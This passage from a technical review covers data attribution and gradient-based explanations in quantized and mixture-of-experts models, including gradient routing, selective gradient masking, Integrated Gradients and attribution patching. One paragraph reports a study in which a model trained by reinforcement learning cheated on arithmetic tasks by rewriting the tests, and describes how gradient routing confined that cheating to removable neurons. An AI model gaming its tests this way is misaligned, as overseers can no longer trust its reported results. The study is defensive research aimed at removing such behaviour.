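With hard routing, the gradients are exact as long as every token keeps its experts, so both methods miss the effect of an update that changes a route. In the earlier three-expert example, the seventh update replaced expert 1 with expert 3 and lowered the error from 10.7 to 4.3, but its gradient product is only about 0.35. The products also miss some connections between examples. If a training token and a test token use different experts in a layer, those experts' parameters contribute nothing to the product, even if the training token changed an earlier layer in a way that later affected the test token's route.

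The idealized version of TracIn avoids these problems because it uses no derivatives. A researcher can replay the updates that training made, with the same rounding and routing, and measure the test loss before and after each one. For the seventh update, this gives the correct fall of 6.4. But real training uses many examples per step, and Garima and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among those examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic.

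### A hundred examples and one boundary

Even with one example per step and a perfect replay, the result can be misleading. Suppose a shadow weight starts at 0.3 and a hundred training examples each raise it by 0.002, which is 1% of the distance to the rounding boundary at 0.5. After 99 examples, the shadow weight is 0.498 and the deployed weight is still 0. The hundredth example raises the shadow weight to 0.5, and the deployed weight becomes 1. The test loss is (q − 1)², so it stays at 1 for 99 steps and then falls to 0.

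The table shows how much of this fall each method attributes to the examples. The last column is for the case with a spare example of the same kind, assuming that these examples stop producing updates once the deployed weight is 1.

| Method | First 99 examples, each | Hundredth example | Total | Total with one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in loss at each step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient products with the STE | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
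| Retraining without one example | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Average over subsets | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Measuring the actual change gives all the credit to the hundredth example, which differs from the others only in coming last. Shuffling the data would put another example last. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should account for this kind of randomness by predicting how the data affect the distribution of outputs over many training runs. Averaging over random orders would give each example 1% of the credit.

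The STE's gradient products correctly give each example an equal share of the credit, but the total is wrong. The slope of the test loss at q = 0 is −2, so each push of 0.002 gets a credit of 0.004, and the hundred credits add up to 0.4 instead of 1. If the weight had started at 0.1 and moved in steps of 0.004, the credits would have added up to 0.8 for the same change in behavior. The total depends on how far the shadow weight started from the boundary.

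Removing any one of the hundred examples and retraining leaves the shadow weight at 0.498, so each example looks fully responsible. If there is one more example than needed, removing any single one makes no difference, so they all look irrelevant. Garima and colleagues criticize leave-one-out comparisons for the same reason when the data contain near-copies. Removing a whole group of similar examples avoids the problem, but requires knowing which examples belong together.

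Shapley values average an example's effect over subsets of the data. They divide credit sensibly among the examples, and the shares add up to the examples' combined effect. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists them among the main families of attribution methods. Computing them exactly would take far more retraining than leaving out one example at a time.

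The gradient products should be more accurate in a network with many quantized weights. Suppose an update moves each of 1,000 evenly spread shadow weights by 1% of the grid spacing. By the crossing law, about ten deployed weights move by a full grid step, so the deployed weights move the same total distance as the shadow weights. If the slope of the loss barely changes over one step, the products should predict the change in loss well on average. On a 2-bit grid, the steps are too large and the weights too bunched together for this argument to hold.

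### Using the wrong update rule

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested training-data attribution in models trained with rounded weights or hard routing. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) comes closest for quantization. It trains the model partly to produce similar attribution maps with and without rounding, but these maps show which parts of an input image matter, not which training examples.

A related mismatch arises because most attribution methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update and adds momentum. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error. To find an example's actual effect, they left it out of one training step, replayed all later steps with the same batches, and recorded the change in the final loss.

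For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation with the correct answer was 0.37 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.73 when it accounted for AdamW. For Llama 3.2-1B at its lowest learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate 12 times as high, the corrected formula reached only 0.28. The formula approximates each update with a straight line, and the errors grow with the size and number of updates.

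Attribution for quantized models should therefore use the updates that training actually made, but that alone won't fix the formula. The formula carries a small change in the weights forward through every later update. A small change in a shadow weight usually doesn't affect later updates, because the deployed weights and their gradients stay the same. It affects them when it makes a weight cross a boundary earlier or later, and derivatives can't represent this. The replay that Deng and colleagues use as the correct answer still works, but each example needs its own replay.

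### What checkpoints show

Researchers rarely have a record of every update, but they may have checkpoints. For a quantized model, it matters whether the checkpoints contain the shadow weights or only the deployed weights. Halfway through the hundred examples, the shadow weight is 0.4 and approaching the boundary, while the deployed weight is still 0. Someone with only the deployed weights would see a sudden change at the end. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, router scores can likewise show two experts approaching a tie before any token changes its route.

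Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared checkpoints of the MoE model OLMoE-1B-7B with those of OLMo-7B, a non-MoE model from the same laboratory. They tested 906 examples of 12 relations, such as a country and its capital. They scored each neuron by how much its output, multiplied by the gate weight in MoE layers, raised the log-probability of the correct answer.

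In OLMoE, the set of most important neurons became more stable during training. In the expert layers, the overlap between the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints rose to 27% by step 70,000, dipped to 17% at step 200,000, and reached 44% by step 1.2 million. In OLMo's corresponding layers, the overlap peaked at 10% and fell to 5% by step 600,000.

Wang and colleagues also report that the top 1% of neurons accounted for 49% of "positive updates" in OLMoE and 26% in OLMo. These updates are increases in neurons' importance scores between checkpoints, not gradient updates. The paper defines the top 1% as the neurons whose scores rose most at a given checkpoint, so the figures do not show that the same neurons kept gaining.

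Wang and colleagues tested the neurons they had identified as important by disabling the top 1% in the feed-forward layers. The share of questions with the correct answer among the model's ten most likely predictions fell by 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo. The researchers conclude that sparsity spreads knowledge over more components. But the two models also differ in depth, training length, active parameters and training data (OLMoE's included more code and mathematics), so the experiment can't isolate the effect of routing.

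Checkpoints show where knowledge is and when it became stable, but not which training examples produced it. OLMoE processed about 4.2 million tokens per step, so it trained on about 420 billion tokens between checkpoints 100,000 steps apart.

### Sending gradients to chosen parameters

Another way to link data to parameters is to decide in advance which parameters certain data may update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this with stop-gradients. The forward pass stays the same, but in the backward pass a mask blocks or reduces the gradient along chosen paths, depending on the data. If the behavior is localized in the chosen parameters, deleting them should remove it.

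They first tried to remove knowledge of forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons and, on selected tokens in stories about trees or forests, reduced or reversed the updates to the original neurons in the same layers. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. When some of the forest stories had no label, this removed the knowledge better than leaving the labeled stories out of training. However, the model performed worse on other stories, and its performance fell further as they routed more data.

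In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on general text, so the deletion was not selective by itself. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two biology documents, the loss remained 0.18 higher on biology text and 0.03 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

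Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the outputs of neurons or layers, which also alters the gradients of earlier layers. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) computes all gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero before the update. It treats three kinds of data differently:

- On data labeled for removal, only the chosen parameters receive updates.
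- On data known to be safe, the forward pass runs with the chosen parameters set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- On unlabeled data, training is normal.

After training, the chosen parameters are set to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The table compares SGTM with filtering the training data. The percentages show how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high percentage means the model lost much of its knowledge. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to return the biology loss to an ordinary model's level.

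| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and it kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter did. On general knowledge, it lost the equivalent of about 5% of training compute (the paper also gives 6%). Filtering improved general knowledge because other articles replaced the removed ones. When a standard method removed knowledge after training, the removal lasted only 50 fine-tuning steps.

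However, the 99% figure overstates how much knowledge the deletion removed. The model was already 85% behind on biology before the deletion, because so few parameters could learn from the labeled articles. A version with more reserved neurons and looser masks is a better test of whether a model stores knowledge in the parameters that receive the gradients. It was 30% behind on biology before the deletion and 88% behind afterward.

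### Why unlabeled data ends up in the same place

Masks alone can't explain why these methods also work on unlabeled examples, because those examples can update every parameter. Labeled examples first build useful features in the chosen parameters. These features then help predict related unlabeled examples, which lowers the error on them, so training pushes the rest of the network less toward learning the same features. Cloud and colleagues call this effect **absorption**.

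"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" reports signs that controlling which parts of a model learn from one word can also affect where the model represents related words. While a 303-million-parameter model was trained, the gradients for predicting the word "California" were routed to a single dimension of its internal representation. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although their gradients were not routed.

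By this account, the chosen parameters must run on the unlabeled data. Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative in which each layer had two experts, one for labeled forest stories and one for everything else, and only one ran at a time. When some forest stories were unlabeled, deleting the forest expert did not remove the ability, because the other expert had learned from those stories. The same limit should apply to top-k routing, because an expert that does not run on a token can't reduce the error on it or receive its gradient.

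Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled data leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and used SGTM to remove its ability in Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, had no label. Afterward, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards.

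Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients on new text without masks. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English text did, relative to the size of the parameters. This supports absorption, but in the rest of the network the gradients from the two languages were similar in size. They suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter more than their size.

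*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) offers a possible reason why an early advantage persists. It proves that in a toy model with three attention heads and small random starting weights, gradient descent concentrates each feature in a single head. Which head this is depends on the starting weights. Labeled data may give the reserved parameters a similar early advantage.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to larger models, with up to 5 billion parameters and a removable module for each sensitive subject. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. These models have no learned router because the data labels determine which modules run during training.

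In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic tasks that it could cheat on by rewriting the test. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, they applied the update only to a small, removable set of added neurons. The trained model cheated on up to 38% of tasks, but almost never after they deleted those neurons. In a control run without this restriction, the model still cheated on about 22% of tasks after they deleted the same neurons.

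## Gradient-based explanations of models that route

Gradients can also help explain a single output of a trained model. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, they are reliable for small changes that don't alter the executed route. But explanations usually concern large changes, such as removing a word or replacing a component, and these can make the routers select other experts.

### Adding up gradients along a path

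The gradient at a single point can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information. For images, the baseline can be a black picture. For text, it can be a set of embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) that are all zero. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

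```
attribution of input i
   = (value of i in the input − value of i in the baseline)
     × average derivative with respect to i along the line
```

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

This agreement is an instance of **completeness**, which means that the attributions of all the inputs add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

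The theorem requires the function to be continuous everywhere, as Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote. Networks built from sigmoids, rectifiers and pooling meet this condition, but a network with top-k routing does not, because its output can jump when one expert replaces another.

### Predicting an intervention

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is to change it and run the model. Nanda gives a typical example in *Attribution Patching*. In one prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". In a method called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the second prompt, replaces one component's value with its value from the first, and measures how far the scores shift from "John" toward "Mary".

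Every component needs its own run, and there can be a great many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron values in a language model with 70 billion parameters reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens. **Attribution patching** replaces the runs with a linear prediction:

```
predicted effect = (new value − old value) · (gradient of the output score at the old value)
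```

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component using two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than actually patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The predictions are decent for small changes, such as changing the output of one attention head, and poor for large ones, such as changing a token's whole internal representation. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real interventions.

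Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses some important components. One cause is saturated attention. When a token already gets almost all of a head's attention, the local slope is close to zero, even though a large change would redirect the head. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for the changed component and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

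A more general correction accounts for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add half the second derivative of the output score in the direction of the change. They compute it with a Hessian-vector product (HVP), which avoids computing the full matrix of second derivatives. For large changes, they divide the path into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one. In this section, HVP1 and HVP5 are the versions with one and five steps.

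On the John-and-Mary task in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching's error on the five most important attention heads was 19.8% of the range of the true effects. HVP1, which uses one step, reduced this error to 8.4%, and HVP5, which uses five, reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, where the changes were unusually large, HVP1 increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while HVP5 reduced it to 18.0%.

Zhang and Wang prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/K² if the second derivative varies smoothly along the path. They argue that standard transformer components satisfy this assumption. Top-k selection violates it, and the models they tested have no routing.

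### A jump that no sample finds

Let t be the position on a path from the original state (t = 0) to the changed one (t = 1). Suppose the output is t² until t = 0.63, where one expert replaces another, and t² + 2 from there on. The output rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 2t and the curvature is 2 on both sides of the switch.

| Method | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching (slope at the start) | 0 |
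| Integrated Gradients, 5 samples | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 samples | 0.95 |
| HVP1 | 1 |
| HVP5 | 1 |
| HVP with 20 steps | 1 |
| Actual change | 3 |

More samples bring Integrated Gradients closer to 1, and the second-order methods reach 1 immediately, but none of them approaches 3. Some samples fall past the switch, where the new expert is running, and the slopes computed there are correct for that expert (1.6 at t = 0.8). The methods still miss the jump because the slopes on either side of it don't depend on its height.

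Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove in general that the total change along a path equals the integral of the slope plus the sum of the jumps, and that finer sampling converges to the integral alone. The remaining error is the net jump, which can be small if two experts produce similar outputs or if several jumps cancel.

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) adds the jumps back to the integral for lending models that combine neural networks with decision trees. The method finds every point where the path crosses a boundary and measures the jump by comparing the output on both sides. When there is only one input, all of the jump belongs to that input.

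When several inputs change, the jump in output from an expert switch can be divided among them in more than one way. Suppose the switch happens when 2a + b exceeds 1.5 and raises the output by 3, and both a and b move from 0 to 1. If we replace the jump with a steep ramp that depends only on 2a + b, Integrated Gradients gives 2 to a and 1 to b, because a moves the sum twice as fast. Changing the inputs one at a time instead gives all 3 to a in either order, because moving a alone triggers the switch and moving b alone doesn't.

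Merrill and colleagues note that differently shaped ramps can also lead to different divisions. They prove that their division is the only one consistent with their axioms, but the proof covers only boundaries at right angles to an input axis, such as a decision tree's test of a single variable. A router compares two scores that both depend on many inputs, so the proof doesn't cover its boundary.

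### Integrated Gradients with frozen and recomputed routes

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures how much of the output Integrated Gradients leaves unattributed in a real MoE model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The model answered 60 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and the method attributed each generated token's score to the tokens before it, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

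Nguyen did this in two ways. In the first, the routers selected experts again at every point on the path. In the second, Nguyen recorded the experts that ran on the real text and forced the same ones at every point, much like routing replay in reinforcement learning, though the gate weights could still change.

The residual is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the score, as a percentage of that change. It can exceed 100%. If the score changes by 1 and the attributions add up to 2.21, the residual is 121%.

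With recomputed routes, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With frozen routes, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Freezing the routes gave the lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200. Nguyen also checked the code on a linear model, where the attributions added up almost perfectly.

The experiment gives good evidence that route changes are a major source of the residual, but they don't explain all of it. A missed jump should leave a residual that levels off as the number of steps grows, whereas this one doubled and then fell by more than half. The sums had evidently not converged, so part of the 47% is ordinary sampling error. The 17% that remained with frozen routes can't come from route changes. It may come partly from using too few steps for the long path from all-zero embeddings to real text, and partly from rounding, since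 the calculation used 16-bit numbers. Nguyen reports a cleaner pattern in some other MoE architectures, with a stable residual for recomputed routes and almost none for frozen ones. Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral looked more like OLMoE.

Freezing the routing also changes the function that the attributions explain. Near the start of the path, the experts selected for the real text receive embeddings that are almost zero, which would never happen in ordinary use. So completeness for the frozen model doesn't make the attributions a correct explanation of the original one.

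Attributions can still be useful when the residual is large. Nguyen tested the rankings by deleting tokens in order of attribution and measuring how quickly the score fell, and by restoring them in the same order and measuring how quickly it recovered. The rankings beat random ones on 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. Residual size was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

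These results are compatible, because a ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the attributions, while completeness depends on their exact total. But random order is a low standard, since a method could beat it comfortably and still underrate a word whose main effect is to change the route.

### Replacing experts in two large models

Xu and colleagues studied model components instead of input words. They used two MoE models, Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters, running 8 of 256 experts per layer) and Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters, running 8 of 128). At the last position of each multiple-choice prompt, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one in each of one, two or three chosen layers. They then measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the strongest competing token.

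The routers in later layers could select different experts after the replacement. To predict the change with gradients, Xu and colleagues gradually shifted each edited layer's output from the original to the new one and applied attribution patching, HVP1 and HVP5 along that path. The routers reselected experts at every sampled point.

The most informative experiment tested 32 combinations of two or three replacements on each of 24 questions. Xu and colleagues ran every combination twice, once normally and once with the later layers restricted to the experts those layers had originally selected. In the restricted run, the gate weights and everything else could still change.

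| | Qwen3.6, free routes | Qwen3.6, fixed routes | Gemma 4, free routes | Gemma 4, fixed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of HVP5 | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of the actual effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Share of the five largest effects that HVP5 found | 63% | 100% | 78% | 98% |

Fixing the later routes almost eliminated the error on every question, while the effects stayed nearly as large. The comparison keeps the model, replacements and prediction method the same, so it is much stronger evidence than a correlation between route changes and errors. The remaining error is far smaller than Nguyen's 17%, probably because exchanging a few experts is a much shorter path than one from all-zero embeddings, and because Xu and colleagues calculated in 32-bit precision.

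The 7% to 9% in the table understates the influence of later route changes, which raise some effects and lower others and so partly cancel out in the average. For example, if they change one effect from 0.10 to 0.16 and another from 0.10 to 0.04, the average size stays at 0.10. For the same combination of replacements, the effects with free and fixed routes differed by 0.058 on average in Qwen3.6, more than half of the average effect, and by 0.123 in Gemma 4. These differences are almost the same size as HVP5's errors with free routes, as one would expect if the gradients were missing mainly the contribution of later switches.

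Such switches were common. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma 4.

Sampling the path more densely barely reduced the average error. On eight combinations per question, going from five steps to twenty changed it from 0.05692 to 0.05691 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.1152 to 0.1134 in Gemma 4. In the example with the jump at 0.63, the second-order prediction stays at 1 regardless of the number of steps.

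### Correcting for later switches

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to predict the effect with free routes. They run the unmodified model once and record the router scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including experts the router did not select. They also compute how a small change in one layer's output would affect later router scores and the final gap between answers. These numbers make up a simplified copy of the model for that prompt.

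To predict the effect of a replacement, the simplified copy works through the layers in order:

1. It calculates how the replacement changes the edited layer's output.
2. It estimates the resulting changes in the next router's scores and repeats the top-k selection with the new scores.
3. If a different expert now makes the top k, it uses that expert's recorded output and passes the change on to the layers after it.

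The copy is too crude to replace the gradient-based prediction, so Xu and colleagues use it only to estimate what the gradients miss. They run it once with the routes free to change and once with the later routes fixed, then add the difference to HVP1's prediction. If HVP1 predicts a change of 0.05, and the copy predicts 0.20 with free routes and 0.06 with fixed ones, the final prediction is 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19. The formula has no adjustable strength and uses no measured effects. Like the attention fix by Kramár and colleagues, it recomputes the step where the linear approximation fails and linearizes the others.

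The table shows average errors on 158 questions from three collections, each with 13 replacements or combinations.

| Model and questions | Attribution patching | HVP1 | HVP5 | HVP1 with correction | Reduction from HVP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.0676 | 0.0629 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0557 | 0.0521 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.0357 | 0.0334 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 62% |
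| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.1478 | 0.1209 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47% |
| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.0975 | 0.0790 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43% |
| Gemma 4, HLE | 0.1031 | 0.0836 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22% |

In Qwen3.6, second derivatives barely improve on attribution patching, while the correction removes more than half of the error. The gain is least certain in the last row, where the difference of 0.0146 has a standard error of 0.0094.

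The corrected method's better predictions also identified more of the combinations with the largest effects. Among the 32 combinations per question, it found 79% of the five largest effects in Qwen3.6, compared with 63% for HVP5. In Gemma 4 it found 83%, compared with 78%, a gain about as large as its standard error. Adding up the measured effects of the individual replacements found 69% and 77%, respectively, so even exact measurements of single replacements miss some of the largest combined effects.

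For now, there is little practical reason to use the correction. In Qwen3.6, preparing the simplified copy took 67 seconds per prompt, and computing HVP1 for the 32 combinations took another 44. Running all 32 interventions took 2.3 seconds and gave exact answers. HVP1 would still be slower with more combinations, because each one needs a separate calculation. That calculation alone took about 19 times as long as the intervention it predicts in Qwen3.6, and about five times as long in Gemma 4.

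The gains also shrink at lower precision. In earlier measurements with 16-bit numbers, the correction reduced HVP5's error on MMLU-Pro by only 6% in Qwen3.6 and 14% in Gemma 4. Xu and colleagues note that rounding of the scores needs separate treatment. This limits how far their main results apply to ordinary 16-bit inference, where rounding can decide which of two experts with nearly equal scores runs.

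When there are only a few dozen candidates, a researcher should run the interventions directly. With millions of candidates, attribution patching is the only method here that covers them all at once, and it makes sense to follow it with real interventions on the components it ranks highest. These follow-up interventions rule out components that only seemed important, but they miss any component that was ranked near zero because its effect depends on a switch in a later layer.

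Kramár and colleagues suggest checking for such omissions by changing random groups of the low-ranked components together and measuring the real effect. In an MoE model, a large effect would need follow-up, because a group can trigger a switch that none of its members would trigger alone.

### What happened and what would have happened

Explanations that freeze the routes and explanations that let them change can both be correct, because they answer different questions. HVP5's near-perfect predictions with fixed routes are therefore not a reason to freeze the routes in every explanation. In the first three-expert example, lowering the second expert's score reduces the layer's output slightly if the same two experts keep running, but nearly triples the output if the third expert can replace the second.

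With frozen routes, an attribution describes how the input words and components contributed to the output along the route that ran. This suits someone who wants to know, for example, which of the selected experts carried a name from the prompt to the answer. Free routes are for asking what the model would have done if a word or component had been different. Someone who plans to reword a prompt or remove an expert from a deployed model needs free routes, because the routers will select experts again after the change.

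A frozen explanation doesn't show why the model took a particular route, which is sometimes what the reader needs to know. Researchers at Anthropic had the same problem with attention. Their attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another, kept each head's attention pattern fixed so that the influences would be linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph showed that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. The researchers report that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts, and they added a separate method to explain the attention scores.

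A router's selection of an expert has no useful derivative, but the margin by which the expert's score clears the cutoff does. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses gradients of this margin to estimate how removing an internal feature would affect an expert's selection. If an expert clears the cutoff by 0.02 and removing a feature would lower the margin by 0.05, the expert would probably drop out. This estimate can explain why a route ran, but predicting the output on another route also requires the outputs of the replacement experts.

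Free routes also have a drawback, because the rest of the model may compensate for the change. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a feature's influence on some attention heads, other heads appeared to compensate. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads. Likewise, an expert that contributed heavily to the original output could look unimportant in a free-route test because the routers select a good substitute.

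"Frozen" can also mean several things. Nguyen and Xu and colleagues fix which experts run but let the gate weights change, and a stricter version would fix the gate weights too. The choice of prompt also matters because it determines the route. Nanda takes the gradient on the prompt that receives the patch, the one that should end in "John", while Kramár and colleagues take it on the prompt that shows the behavior. In an MoE model the two prompts may activate different experts, and then the two gradients describe different computations whether or not the route is frozen.

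Nguyen proposes that researchers report five choices with every attribution: the score they explain, what they hold fixed, which output they explain, how the model generated it, and which features can receive credit. Several of these choices affect the attribution as much as routing does. In OLMoE, the model's earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the user's question received 25%. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and attributed only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its raw score changed about two of the five.

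Interventions on a short list of components take little time, so researchers can run each one twice, as Xu and colleagues did, once with the recorded experts and once with the router free to choose. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that came from later layers selecting other experts.

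## Interpretability tools with altered backward passes

Some tools for explaining networks change the rules of the backward pass. The network runs as usual, but the backward pass no longer computes its derivative. The result can be a misleading picture or a better prediction than the true gradient gives.

### Guided backpropagation

A saliency map, the simplest gradient explanation of an image classifier, shows the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel. These maps look noisy. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, produces much sharper pictures by changing how the signal passes back through the network's ReLUs.

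A ReLU's true derivative passes the backward signal only where the ReLU's input was positive. DeconvNet, an older method, passes it only where the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes it only where both are positive.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | True gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
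| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a brighter pixel raises the inputs of two active units equally, and the backward signals reaching those units are 2 and −3. The true derivative is −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the class score. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives 2, which wrongly indicates that brightening the pixel raises the score.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation's pictures look so good. They analyzed a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. The filters that respond to an image patch point in roughly the same direction as the patch, so their average resembles it. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with weights that are never negative, and the sum approximately recovers the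 image. The true gradient adds up the same filters with both positive and negative weights, which leaves noise. Choosing another class changes the weights in guided backpropagation, but they are still never negative, so the sum still resembles the image. About a thousand small color filters are enough to recover the image closely.

The proof covers networks with random weights, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Nie and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 classifier a picture of a tabby cat and computed explanations for several randomly chosen classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, while the visualizations from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

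Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two general tests of this suspicion. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compares the new explanation with the original. The second trains another network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares the two networks' explanations of the same test images. An explanation that barely changes can't be showing what the network learned. The researchers measured similarity with rank correlations and two measures of image structure.

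Plain gradients passed the test, because their maps changed when researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided backpropagation's maps did not change however many layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

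*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) narrows this conclusion. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had learned to recognize, and it passed the modified tests, as plain gradients did. Its pictures can therefore depend on the trained weights when the image contains something irrelevant to the network's task. The paper also points out that nobody knows the correct map. Passing such a test shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and neither the original tests nor the modified ones measure how the class score changes when a highlighted pixel changes.

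### Learning thresholds in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives each direction, or feature, a score and sets most of the scores to zero. Its decoder adds up the remaining directions, weighted by their scores. Researchers treat the features as candidates for the concepts the model uses.

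With an ordinary ReLU, a feature irrelevant to a token can still have a small positive score and stay active. Lowering all the feature's scores removes these false positives but also shrinks the correct ones. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead used a JumpReLU, which leaves a score z unchanged above a threshold θ and sets it to zero below. Each feature has its own learned threshold. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active feature.

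Like the threshold in the earlier filter example, θ has no useful gradient on any single input. In the backward pass, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore substitute

```
derivative of the feature's output with respect to θ  =  −(θ/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)
derivative of the feature count with respect to θ     =  −(1/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)
```

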